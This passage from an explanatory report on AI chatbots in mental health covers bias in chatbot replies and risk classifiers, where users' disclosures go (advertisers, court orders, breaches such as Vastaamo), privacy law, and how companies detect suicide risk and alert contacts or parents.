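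A user's race can affect the tone of a reply as well as its content. In *Can AI Relate?* (2024), Saadia Gabriel and colleagues studied this using posts from mental health forums on Reddit. GPT-4 could infer a poster's race from direct statements and from indirect cues. Its replies to Black posters scored 2% to 13% lower on empathy than its replies to a control group. The gap is modest, GPT-4 is now an old model, and an empathy score doesn't measure whether a reply helped. But if the gap recurs in every conversation, it could affect whether Black users feel understood and keep using a tool.

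Evidence from actual users is scarce. Shankar and colleagues found concerns about algorithmic bias in 12 of their 27 studies, and about limits of language or culture in 12. In one of these studies, outcomes were systematically worse for males, adolescents and people from the Middle East and North Africa. The same groups don't always do worse. In another study, men formed slightly stronger bonds with a chatbot than women did, at 3.88 against 3.65 on the researchers' scale. LGBTQ+ people, autistic people and survivors of abuse reported finding chatbots particularly valuable.

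Language may matter even when the user's identity is unknown. A service using either of the two models that rated depression as less severe in Chinese than in English could offer less help to people who write in Chinese. The English ratings might have been too high, so the comparison does not show which ratings were more accurate. To find out, bilingual clinicians would need to rate the same material in both languages. Researchers would also need messages written by native speakers, because messages translated from English leave out the ways Chinese speakers would describe distress themselves.

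### When identity should matter

A chatbot that ignored identity would also fail people. If a teenager writes that their parents have threatened to throw them out for being gay, sexuality, housing and safety are all part of the problem. A good reply would address the threat and might mention a service for young LGBTQ+ people. Researchers who swapped "gay" for "straight" in the message would find a large difference between the two replies, and that difference would be appropriate.

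Callihoo and colleagues propose a workable rule that a disclosed identity should affect a chatbot's reply only when it is clearly connected to the concern, and that comparable disclosures should be treated alike unless the context gives a reason not to. By this rule, discussing rejection with the teenager responds to their circumstances, while suggesting it to the man with chronic pain is stereotyping. When the connection is unclear, the chatbot can ask whether the person thinks their identity is related to the concern.

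The same distinction applies to classifiers. Including military sexual trauma gives the model relevant information about something that happened to that patient. Giving a man extra points because he is divorced applies an average for divorced men that may not fit him at all. Averages can still improve predictions, and a model without them may miss more people. Their use is easiest to defend when the response to a high score is helpful and the developer has checked that using them doesn't cause any group to lose access to care.

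### Which corrections have worked

Researchers have documented bias much more often than they have corrected it. McCalla and colleagues cite a systematic review in which only a minority of clinical AI studies addressed racial or ethnic bias. Most of that minority adjusted the training data, for instance by giving some groups more weight, and did not check whether patients benefited.

Correcting the label is among the best-supported ways to reduce bias. McCalla and colleagues report that changes to the data and the algorithm substantially reduced bias in the care-allocation tool that had used costs as a proxy for need. The study of death reports also improved the identification of suicides among Black people, which would give future prediction models better labels. Kaiser Permanente's model of suicide attempts passed an audit that models of suicide deaths had failed. This may be because attempts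 are more common than deaths, which gives a model more cases to learn from in each group, but the models also differed in other ways.

Adding data from a group to correct its under-representation has had mixed results. It helped with the death reports but not with Facebook posts, where a model trained on Black users predicted their depression no better than one trained on White users. Adding more public posts can't help when those posts lack the signal the model needs.

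Setting a separate threshold for each group can equalise sensitivity whenever the scores contain useful information about both groups, but it follows from the formula that the difference in false positive rates or PPV will grow. This would have worked badly for Coley's models. Their AUC was 0.60 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, so finding most of the suicides in that group would have required flagging a large share of its patients.

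Instructions may help reduce bias in chatbots. In the study by Gabriel and colleagues, differences in empathy were no longer significant when the researchers explicitly told GPT-4 to take the poster's demographic attributes into account. This result runs against the intuition that a fair model should not notice race. However, the same instruction could produce more of the needless attention that Callihoo and colleagues found, so it should be tested for both problems before it is adopted.

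The experiment on eating disorders suggests a simpler approach. When the description included explicit symptoms, the models gave everyone the same diagnosis, and they relied on identity only when the symptoms were vague. A chatbot might therefore be much less biased if it asked about fear of weight gain, eating habits and mood before suggesting a diagnosis. McCalla and colleagues did not test this, but researchers could easily do so by letting the models ask questions about the same ambiguous cases, supplying the same answers for every patient, and checking whether the gaps disappear.

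## Where mental health disclosures go

Asking more questions might make a chatbot fairer, but every answer adds to a record of the user's mental health. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has had suicidal thoughts since losing her job. The company that runs it now holds a copy of her message, even though she may feel that she has told nobody. The company's staff and suppliers, as well as advertisers, lawyers, police and thieves, may be able to read the message or learn something from it.

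### Phones, servers and human readers

The easiest copy of a chatbot conversation to obtain is the one on the user's phone. The Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* describes a Washington Post review that found chatbot transcripts in the public record of a dozen court cases over two years. In many of them, police or an opposing party had searched the user's device and didn't need the chatbot company's help.

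The company keeps another copy. OpenAI retains tens of billions of ChatGPT logs in the ordinary course of business, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Employees and contractors read a small share of such logs, because software has flagged a conversation as dangerous or because developers want people to rate the replies. Google has warned Gemini users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. It has also kept reviewed chats for up to three years, even when the user deleted them.

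Many users don't expect other people to read their chats. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that staff at outside companies review conversations without consent. The plaintiffs put the number of conversations in the millions.

A therapy app may send the woman's messages to another company, because many developers use a supplier's LLM instead of running their own. She may never have seen that supplier's name. This arrangement can sometimes protect her better, because suppliers often promise business customers stricter limits on storing messages and training on them than they offer the public.

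### Advertising trackers

An advertising platform can learn that someone wants therapy without seeing their conversations. BetterHelp, an online service that matches clients with human therapists, asked new clients about depression, suicidal thoughts and medication, and told them their answers would "stay private between you and your counselor". In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that BetterHelp had passed email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising.

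One method was to upload clients' email addresses to Facebook so that it could show BetterHelp's adverts to similar people. According to the complaint, as summarised in Akerman's *FTC Cracks Down on BetterHelp's Sharing of Health Information for Advertising*, BetterHelp sent lists of over 7 million addresses in 2017 and 2018, and Facebook matched over 4 million of them to its users.

BetterHelp had hashed the addresses, using a formula to turn each one into a string of letters and numbers. The same address always produces the same string, so a platform can hash its own users' addresses and look for matches. Privacy + Security Academy (2023) notes that the FTC alleged BetterHelp knew Facebook could recover the addresses. From each match, Facebook could learn that a particular user had sought therapy. BetterHelp had also set no limits on what the platforms did with the data, so they could use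 it for their own research and to improve their advertising.

The FTC finalized its order later that year, requiring BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million in partial refunds and stop sharing health data for advertising. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* lists further duties, including an independent privacy assessment every two years for 20 years. BetterHelp must also ask the platforms to delete the data they received, although deletion can't reverse whatever they had already learned from it. BetterHelp said the settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing (Fortune, 2023).

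Cerebral, an American company that offers psychiatric treatment online, used tracking pixels, which are pieces of code that advertising platforms supply for other companies' websites. When a visitor opens a page or submits a form, the code makes the visitor's browser send a report to the platform. A pixel in Cerebral's sign-up survey sent Meta people's answers about mental health symptoms, along with information that could identify them, according to The Markup's *Cerebral to Pay $7 Million Fine and Limit Health Data Use* (2024).

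The FTC alleged that Cerebral had given LinkedIn, Snapchat, TikTok and others sensitive data on nearly 3.2 million people, including names, prescriptions and medical histories. Cerebral also mailed promotional cards without envelopes to over 6,000 patients, with wording that appeared to reveal their diagnosis. For more than seven months in 2021, former employees could still open patients' records. Its patient portal sometimes showed one patient's files to another who had signed in at the same time.

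Cerebral agreed to pay about $7 million and to stop using health information for most advertising. Most of the money went to refunds for customers whom Cerebral had kept charging when they tried to cancel. The civil penalty was $10 million, but the FTC accepted $2 million because Cerebral couldn't afford the rest. The $2 million comes to about 63 cents for each person whose data Cerebral had shared, and a penalty that small is unlikely to deter a company with more money.

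Chatbot companies have since started selling adverts. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose adverts, though not conversations about health. When OpenAI announced adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised to keep them away from discussions of mental health and not to sell conversations to advertisers. To keep mental health conversations separate from advertising, a company needs software that recognises them. Software that misses hints of depression would let adverts appear beside them.

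### Training data

Companies can also use disclosures to build products. Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers answer texts from people in crisis, shared anonymised conversations with Loris.ai, which sold customer service software. Loris used them to develop AI that helps service agents judge a customer's mood, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*.

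The charity owned part of Loris and stood to gain from the arrangement. Becker's Hospital Review's *Suicide hotline ends data sharing with own for-profit after ethics concerns* reports that Loris had pledged the charity a share of the profits and that the two had the same chief executive for more than a year. Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices* reports that texters had to agree to the sharing before they could reach a counsellor.

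Politico revealed the arrangement in January 2022, and Crisis Text Line ended it within days. In *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service*, the charity said it had removed identifying details, that Loris had not accessed any data since early 2020, and that it had asked Loris to delete the data it held. The charity also added a short summary to the top of its terms.

The charity said in its defence that nobody could identify the texters. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, replied that commercial use of such messages is wrong however thoroughly they are anonymised. EPIC's argument is stronger, because people in crisis who must accept the terms before getting help are in no position to refuse, and they wrote to the charity to stay alive, not to improve customer service software.

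Companies train general-purpose chatbots on users' conversations on a much larger scale. OpenAI has used conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts for training by default, though users can switch this off. Anthropic changed its terms in 2025 to ask Claude users for permission to train on their chats, and it keeps the chats of those who agree for up to five years instead of 30 days. Deleting a chat can keep it out of future training, but can't remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

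*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight US states filed in October 2026, alleging, among other things, that OpenAI collected and used children's data without proper consent and without adequately checking users' ages. A mother and her two children filed a proposed class action over the same issue that week.

### Courts and police

A conversation can become evidence even if its author did nothing wrong. In 2023, a teenager identified in court records as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that social media had damaged his mental health. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) reports that the history included a question about what his father had meant by a remark on the possible settlement. According to TechSpot's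 *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026), his lawyer told the Post that the chats did not affect the outcome. But anyone who sues over psychological harm now has reason to expect the other side to ask for their chats.

A user's chats can also become part of a lawsuit that doesn't involve the user. In a copyright suit by the New York Times and other publishers, a court ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had erased. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

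The court then ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that OpenAI chose them at random from conversations held between December 2022 and November 2024. The sample left out business and education accounts and customers using OpenAI's programming interface. It could therefore include mental health disclosures made to ChatGPT, but not those made to therapy apps built on that interface.

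OpenAI offered to hand over only the conversations relevant to the publishers, which it would search for itself, but the court rejected the offer, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In January 2026 a second judge upheld the order, finding that the first judge had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests against the relevance of the documents", as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that two months later the court ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs.

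OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If the rate was similar in earlier years, these 20 million conversations would include about 10,000 such messages even at one message each, and most conversations are longer. The publishers' lawyers want evidence of copying, but they and their experts can also read these messages.

Governments ask for far fewer conversations, though their requests are growing quickly. The table combines figures from OpenAI's reports for late 2024 and late 2025 with those in its *Trust & transparency*. Content requests are for the conversations themselves, and non-content requests are for other account information.

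| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts, compared with 17 a year earlier. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so the chance that a government will obtain any one person's chats this way is tiny. OpenAI's (2026) policy is to give governments user data only in response to valid legal process or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. In civil cases, OpenAI (2026) says it will notify users before disclosing anything, where legally possible and appropriate. It also reports some threats to the police on its own initiative.

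Courts have only begun to decide whether chats with AI tools can be confidential. Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* (2026) describes two rulings from February 2026. In New York, a judge held that documents a criminal defendant had created with a public AI tool were not privileged. The National Association of Attorneys General (2026) explains that the defendant had used Claude without a lawyer's direction, under terms that allowed its maker to disclose data in legal disputes. In Michigan, a judge protected the ChatGPT queries of a woman representing herself in an employment case because they were preparation for litigation.

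Neither case involved therapy. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1996 that federal courts can't force a licensed psychotherapist to reveal what a patient said in treatment. A chatbot has no licence, so the woman in the example probably isn't protected. Courts could extend the privilege, but they would have to weigh it against other people's interests. In December 2026 a federal judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep secret the ChatGPT records of the person who carried out the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada, which killed eight people. The judge ordered the records released with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

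### Theft and extortion at Vastaamo

The worst known theft of therapy records was from Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics. It kept therapists' notes in a central database that was poorly protected from the internet. An intruder copied the records of about 33,000 patients, probably in 2018. In the autumn of 2020, an extortionist demanded 40 bitcoins, then worth roughly €450,000, from Vastaamo and began to publish patients' records in batches.

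When Vastaamo didn't pay, the extortionist emailed patients and demanded €200 in bitcoin within 24 hours, or €500 after that. The records named the patients, some of them children, and contained what they had told their therapists about abuse, affairs and suicidal thoughts. Paying offered little protection, since the records were already circulating online.

Finland's data protection authority fined Vastaamo €608,000 for failing to secure the records and failing to report an earlier breach. By then the company was bankrupt. In April 2024 a district court sentenced a man to six years and three months in prison for the theft and extortion, and he appealed.

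A bank can cancel a stolen card number, but nobody can take back a leaked disclosure of childhood abuse. Disclosures made only to a licensed human therapist can also leak, as they did at Vastaamo, where the therapists kept their patients' confidence but their employer stored the notes badly. A large chatbot company can afford better security than a chain of clinics, but it also holds the disclosures of far more people in one place.

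### Conditions inferred from ordinary data

The woman in the example chose to mention her suicidal thoughts, but software can also infer a mental health condition from data in which the person never mentions one. Benton, Coppersmith and Dredze (2017) point out in *Ethical Research Protocols for Social Media Health Research* that researchers often build such tools, and that the resulting labels can be sensitive even when every post behind them is public. They advise researchers to plan how to protect the labels before creating them, for instance by storing them apart from the posts and linking the two only through an anonymous code.

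De Choudhury's estimates of mood and anxiety relied partly on data that contained no words. A company with similar data could make such estimates and keep them in a customer's file without asking about health, even if the customer had disclosed nothing and nobody had leaked anything.

Such estimates are often wrong, and a wrong label can do harm even if it reveals little about the person. An insurer or employer who believes it may treat a healthy person as ill, and people can't correct a label they don't know about. Better models would reduce these mistakes, but they would also reveal more about the people they label correctly.

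### Text without names

Crisis Text Line and OpenAI removed identifying details before sharing conversations. Removing these details makes re-identification harder, but text is hard to anonymize because the events a person describes can reveal who they are.

The simplest way to trace a disclosure to the person who made it is through a quotation. If a researcher quotes a public post word for word, a reader can paste the sentence into a search engine and find the account. Benton and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers de-identify messages before presenting them in public. Twitter users may know that anyone can read their posts, but most expect a small audience of followers.

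Rare combinations of details can also identify someone. Suppose a message mentions that its author is a nurse, has twins and grew up in Norway. In an invented city of one million people, one person in 50 is a nurse, one in 100 has twins and one in 1,000 grew up in Norway. If these facts are unrelated, the share of people who fit all three is:

1/50 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 5,000,000

On average, only 0.2 people in the city would match all three facts, so if the message's author lives there, the chance that nobody else matches is about 82%. A colleague who already knows these facts could recognise the author and read everything else in the message. Deleting the name, address and phone number would not prevent this. Deleting every rare detail might, but the conversation is often about those details.

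Ford, Shepherd and colleagues (2021), in *Toward an Ethical Framework for the Text Mining of Social Media*, describe two data releases that went wrong, neither involving therapy. In 2008 researchers published Facebook data on an entire year group at an unnamed university, and others soon worked out which university it was. That didn't identify each student, but it left outsiders with far fewer people to search. In 2016 Danish researchers published the usernames, ages, locations and sexual preferences of 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid without trying to anonymise the data.

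### Public posts and consent

In October 2014 the British charity Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, an app that monitored Twitter. A user who signed up received an email whenever someone they followed posted words the app associated with distress. Samaritans did not ask permission from the people whose posts it scanned, or tell them when it sent an alert about them. The charity pointed out that the tweets were public and hoped friends would notice cries for help they might otherwise have missed. Critics replied that the app could also alert a bully or an abusive former partner when someone was most vulnerable. Samaritans suspended the app after nine days and later closed it permanently.

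The following spring, Mikal, Hurst and Conway held five focus groups to ask 26 Twitter users what they thought about this kind of monitoring (*Ethical issues in using Twitter for population-level depression monitoring*, 2016). Sixteen of the participants reported a diagnosis of depression. Many participants thought that posting in public implied consent, because users had chosen a free, public site and could make their accounts private or leave if they objected.

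But the same discussions showed that participants didn't fully understand what they were supposedly consenting to. Some believed their old posts had effectively vanished because Twitter's pages wouldn't scroll back that far. Others felt safe because they had few followers. Many didn't know that software could search everyone's posts for patterns. One woman, who generally supported such research, described posting as "screaming into the void, and someone is listening".

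The purpose of the monitoring mattered more to participants than whether the posts were public. Most of them accepted counts of how many people in a region seemed depressed, if nobody could identify individuals. One compared this to fluoride in the water supply, which people accept without being asked because it does more good than harm. Participants were much less comfortable with software that singled people out. One woman with a history of depression said that being told she seemed low might make her feel worse. Yet several participants liked the idea of a psychiatrist tracking a patient's posts between appointments, if the patient agreed.

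By these standards, Samaritans Radar was close to the worst case, because it singled people out and notified their acquaintances without their consent. The best argument for it also came from the focus groups, where some participants admitted rolling their eyes at gloomy posts or unfollowing the people who wrote them, which software wouldn't do. But an app could serve the same purpose with consent by letting people nominate friends to receive alerts, as OpenAI's Trusted Contact now does.

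The focus groups were small and their members were mostly young, male and from Reddit, so they can't show what Twitter users in general believe. Mikal and colleagues cite another study in which nearly 60% of users opposed any research use of their social media data. Ford and colleagues reviewed 47 articles and reports and found that commentators broadly accept research on public posts without individual consent if the users stay anonymous. That argument is reasonable for regional statistics but weaker for research that publishes quotations or individual records, where anonymity is hard to guarantee.

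Companies rely on a similar idea of consent when they point to their terms of service. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss a privacy suit, arguing that the plaintiff had accepted terms that allow the company to disclose prompts to third parties. Courts often enforce such agreements, but accepting one is very weak evidence of what a user wants. One of Mikal's participants called Twitter's terms "a wall of text that no one ever reads". Arnold & Porter's *FTC Bans Health Information for Advertising* (2024) recounts that Cerebral's privacy policy at one point ran to over seven single-spaced pages and eventually to fifteen.

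### Why HIPAA misses many apps

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) applies only to certain organisations, although Americans often assume that the law protects all health information. HIPAA covers health insurers, the clearing houses that process their claims, healthcare providers who bill or exchange other standard records electronically, and suppliers that handle patient data for any of these.

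Protection therefore depends on who holds the information. If the woman types her message into her hospital's patient portal, HIPAA limits what the hospital and its suppliers may do with it. HIPAA usually doesn't apply if she types the same words into a chatbot she downloaded herself, because the developer is neither her provider nor working for one. The same is true of most mood trackers and self-help apps.

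Even where HIPAA applies, it doesn't guarantee good practice. TechTarget notes that in 2023 Cerebral told the US health department that its use of pixels was a data breach affecting more than 3.1 million people. Cerebral had been using pixels since its launch in October 2019.

Outside HIPAA, the main federal protection is the FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices. Six of the eight counts against BetterHelp concerned what it had misrepresented or failed to disclose, including a seal on its website that falsely suggested its HIPAA compliance had been officially checked. Relying on deception claims gives companies a reason to promise less. The other two counts treated sharing health information without clear consent or reasonable safeguards as unfair, whatever the company had said, but BetterHelp settled, so no court ruled on that theory. Some states have filled part of the gap. Washington's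 My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers health information outside HIPAA, including conditions that a company infers from other data.

### Inferred health data in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to health data whether a hospital, a chatbot company or an advertiser holds it. It prohibits processing such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or medical care. The law defines health data broadly, as personal data about physical or mental health that reveal something about a person's health status.

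The EU's highest court has extended this protection to some inferences. In 2022 it held that publishing the name of an official's partner could amount to processing data about the official's sexual orientation, because readers could deduce it. In 2024 it ruled that orders for medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even when the medicines need no prescription and the customer may have bought them for someone else. By this reasoning, a depression score computed from someone's posts or phone movements should count as health data, even if the score is wrong. The court has not settled how far the principle reaches, so it is less clear whether the posts themselves would count. If every message were health data because an algorithm might detect depression in it, almost all personal data would fall under the strictest rules.

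The GDPR also contains an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public". It may cover a tweet in which someone says they have depression, but someone who posts holiday photographs has not published a diagnosis, even if software can infer one. In a 2024 case about Meta, the court held that a man who had spoken publicly about his sexuality had not thereby allowed the company to use other data about it for advertising. The operator of an app like Samaritans Radar would therefore find it hard to rely on this exception today.

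The GDPR's strong rules applied to Vastaamo's patient records from May 2018, but they did not protect the patients. The law gave the data protection authority grounds for a fine only after the patients had been harmed.

### Audits of privacy policies

Before choosing an app, a user can check little except its privacy policy. Shankar and colleagues cite an audit of five therapy chatbots sold directly to the public, whose privacy policies scored only 50% on CAPE-II, a framework for evaluating such chatbots. Such a score can show that a policy omits important information, but not whether the company keeps its promises. BetterHelp's promises, for example, would have reassured someone reading its policy.

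In a study published in 2019, Huckvale, Torous and Larsen recorded the data sent out by 36 popular apps for depression and quitting smoking, and compared it with each app's privacy policy. Of these apps, 33 sent data to other companies, and 29 sent data to Google or Facebook for advertising or analytics. Only 12 of the 28 apps that sent data to Google disclosed this, and only 6 of the 12 that sent data to Facebook did.

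The apps have changed since then, so these figures may not describe the current market, but the method is still the better one. However, it only records what leaves a phone, so an auditor cannot use it to see what a company does with a conversation after receiving it. For example, monitoring a texter's phone could not have revealed Crisis Text Line's arrangement with Loris.

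## Where privacy conflicts with safety, accuracy and fairness

A chatbot company could prevent many exposures of private data by not reading or storing conversations and not asking users about themselves, but then it couldn't notice when a user was in danger. Researchers would also have no clinical records to build better labels from, and nobody could find out whether a tool worked badly for Black or gay users.

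### How companies detect and report risk

Encryption doesn't settle the conflict between privacy and safety. When two people exchange end-to-end encrypted messages, the company that carries them can't read them. But a chatbot is one of the two parties to the conversation. *AI Systems in Text-Based Online Counselling* (Steigerwald, Burghardt and colleagues, 2026) points out that the system must decrypt a message before it can reply, so the text is readable during processing. Even when the text stays encrypted, records of when someone logs on can reveal how often that person is in crisis.

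Anthropic has the least intrusive published procedure of the three companies compared here. A small model scans active conversations on Claude.ai and triggers a banner with helplines if it detects possible suicidal thoughts. The banner also appears for fiction about suicide and for people who want to help a friend. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the company does not send conversations to the helplines, and using them has no consequences for the user's account. Anthropic has separate internal procedures for concerns that reach it in other ways, such as a report from another user, but its protocol doesn't specify whether these can lead to a call to the police.

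OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature lets adult ChatGPT users choose someone in advance to be notified if a conversation raises a serious concern about suicide. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, when automated monitoring flags a conversation, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. Trained reviewers read the conversation only after this warning, and OpenAI aims to complete each review in under an hour. OpenAI notifies the contact only if the reviewers find a serious concern. The short message states that suicide came up in a potentially worrying way and includes none of the chat.

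In August 2025, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private. Three weeks later its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would try to contact the parents of a suicidal user under 18. If it couldn't reach them, it would contact the authorities in case of imminent harm, according to his statement quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI announces measures to protect teens using ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes a system in which reviewers check flagged conversations on linked accounts and alert parents to signs of acute distress, unless the parents have opted out. Parents can't read the chats, and either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*.

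In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI promises to notify the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. For adults at risk of self-harm, the document describes crisis resources, encouragement to seek help and the Trusted Contact feature, which OpenAI was then about to launch, but it does not mention notifying the police.

In July 2026, Meta began alerting parents who use Instagram's supervision tools when their teenager's chats with Meta AI suggest a risk of suicide or self-harm. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) explains that a dedicated AI system flags chats and a person reviews each one before an alert goes out. When the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent. It is also building a way to contact the emergency services about adults and teenagers at imminent risk. Meta already does this for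 posts on Facebook and Instagram, where it made over 19,000 referrals in 2025. It gives no figures on what happened to the people it referred.

All three companies prefer a false alarm to a missed case. This is reasonable for a banner, which the user can dismiss, but harder to defend for an alert to a parent, because some teenagers are in distress about their parents. An alert that never mentions sexuality could still cause a gay teenager in a hostile home the kind of harm that Gaggle's alerts caused, because the parents will ask what is wrong. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was exploring whether teenagers could name another trusted contact, with parental oversight. That would help these teenagers only if their parents couldn't veto the choice.

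### The therapist's duty

Therapists face the same conflict. They must keep what clients tell them confidential, but the American Psychological Association's ethics code lets them disclose it, where the law permits, to protect the client or others from harm. Psychologists are supposed to explain these limits at the start.

The best-known exception comes from California. In 1969 a student told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her. In 1976 the state's supreme court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim of a dangerous patient, which may mean warning that person. Other states have since adopted different versions of the duty, and some permit a warning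 but don't require one. The duty concerns danger to others, and in 1978 a California appeal court declined to require a psychiatrist to warn the parents of a suicidal patient.

OpenAI's published rules on police involvement also distinguish danger to others from danger to oneself, but the company is in a different position from a therapist. A therapist who is worried about a client can ask what the client meant, agree on a safety plan and arrange voluntary care before telling anyone. A company's reviewer doesn't know the user and usually can't ask them anything. The therapist also hears only what clients choose to say in treatment, whereas a classifier scans messages from people who came for other reasons, such as help with an essay.

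In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) compares conversations with AI to those with doctors and lawyers and argues for similar protection. The comparison is a persuasive argument against letting outsiders demand transcripts. But doctors and lawyers are trained, hold licences that a regulator can revoke, and are liable for bad decisions. A company that wants the same protection should expect comparable duties.

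### Whether monitoring keeps people silent

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, told ChatGPT that she was suicidal but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She died by suicide in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes nearly 1,800 pages of conversation, in which ChatGPT recommended a crisis line. An alert might have brought help from people who did not know how ill she was. But if she had expected ChatGPT to alert someone, she might not have told it either.

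*Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information and Seek Future Health Care*, a 1997 trial by Carol Ford and colleagues, provides some evidence on this effect. Each of 562 American high school students heard a recording of a doctor's visit in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised confidentiality with exceptions, or made no promise. Either promise raised the share willing to disclose sensitive information from 39% to 46.5%. The share willing to return for another visit was 72% after the promise of complete confidentiality and 62% after the promise with exceptions.

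These were intentions about an imaginary doctor, so the effect may be larger or smaller for chatbots, but its direction is plausible. The people Purohit and Heuer interviewed often took responsibility for protecting their own privacy when they used chatbots, and some users would probably disclose less if they expected an alert.

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 suicidal users would confide in a chatbot that never alerts anyone, and that a quarter of those 600 would stop if the company introduced alerts. If the system detects two-thirds of the remaining 450, it can alert someone about 300 people, but 150 have lost an outlet. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the alerts help and how much confiding in the chatbot helped before, neither of which is known.

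Consent eases the conflict between privacy and safety, because people who choose their own contact have less reason to hide their distress. But a system that relies on consent covers few people. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer opened a new ChatGPT account and saw no mention of the feature, Trusted Contact. When she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR it had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

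People in support groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside had asked for such a feature so that they could choose someone while thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, told NPR that people who have never talked about their suicidal thoughts may be reluctant to enrol because they often believe they are a burden to others. Offering the feature to everyone at sign-up would reach more people before a crisis, but it wouldn't help those who decline.

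### Detection on the phone

A model that runs on the user's own phone can check text for signs of risk without sending it to a company. In *Menta*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025) adapted a 4-billion-parameter model to classify social media posts. They trained it on six tasks at once using Reddit posts, and compressed it by storing each weight with fewer bits. It ran on an iPhone 15 Pro Max using about 3 gigabytes of memory.

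The table compares Menta with two larger models from earlier work. The last column, calculated from the mix of labels, shows the accuracy of a program that always gives the most common answer.

| Task | Menta | Mental-Alpaca | Mental-FLAN-T5 | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress, yes or no | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Depression, yes or no | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Depression, four levels | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
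| Suicidal thoughts, yes or no | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Suicide risk, yes or no | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Suicide risk, five levels | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.34 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that Menta matches the larger models on stress and depression but not on suicide risk. The comparison is rough, because the earlier work reported balanced accuracy, which counts every category equally. Menta's own figures are still discouraging on the yes-or-no suicide risk task, where a mistake matters most. It was right far less often than a program that called everyone at risk would have been. Part of the shortfall arose because its training discouraged it from favouring common answers, and the test included only about 100 people, but Menta would still be a poor basis for an alert.

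Small models will improve, and a phone could show a helpline banner without anyone else learning why. But Menta only classifies text, so someone who talks to a chatbot on a company's servers still has to send the messages there. Running a classifier on a phone also doesn't settle who should be told about the results. If a parent gets an alert, the teenager loses privacy at home even though the company never sees the conversation.

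### Clinical records that researchers can't share

Shani and Stade attribute the field's reliance on weak proxies partly to the difficulty of accessing clinical data. A useful dataset needs both a patient's words and a diagnosis, which together can expose the patient.

De-identification is the usual first step. Under HIPAA, a hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers and most dates, or have an expert certify that the risk of re-identification is very small. Software can remove many of the identifiers in clinical notes, but even a low error rate can leave some behind. If a record contains 50 identifying details and the software has an independent 98% chance of catching each one, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Removing more detail lowers the risk but makes the record less useful.

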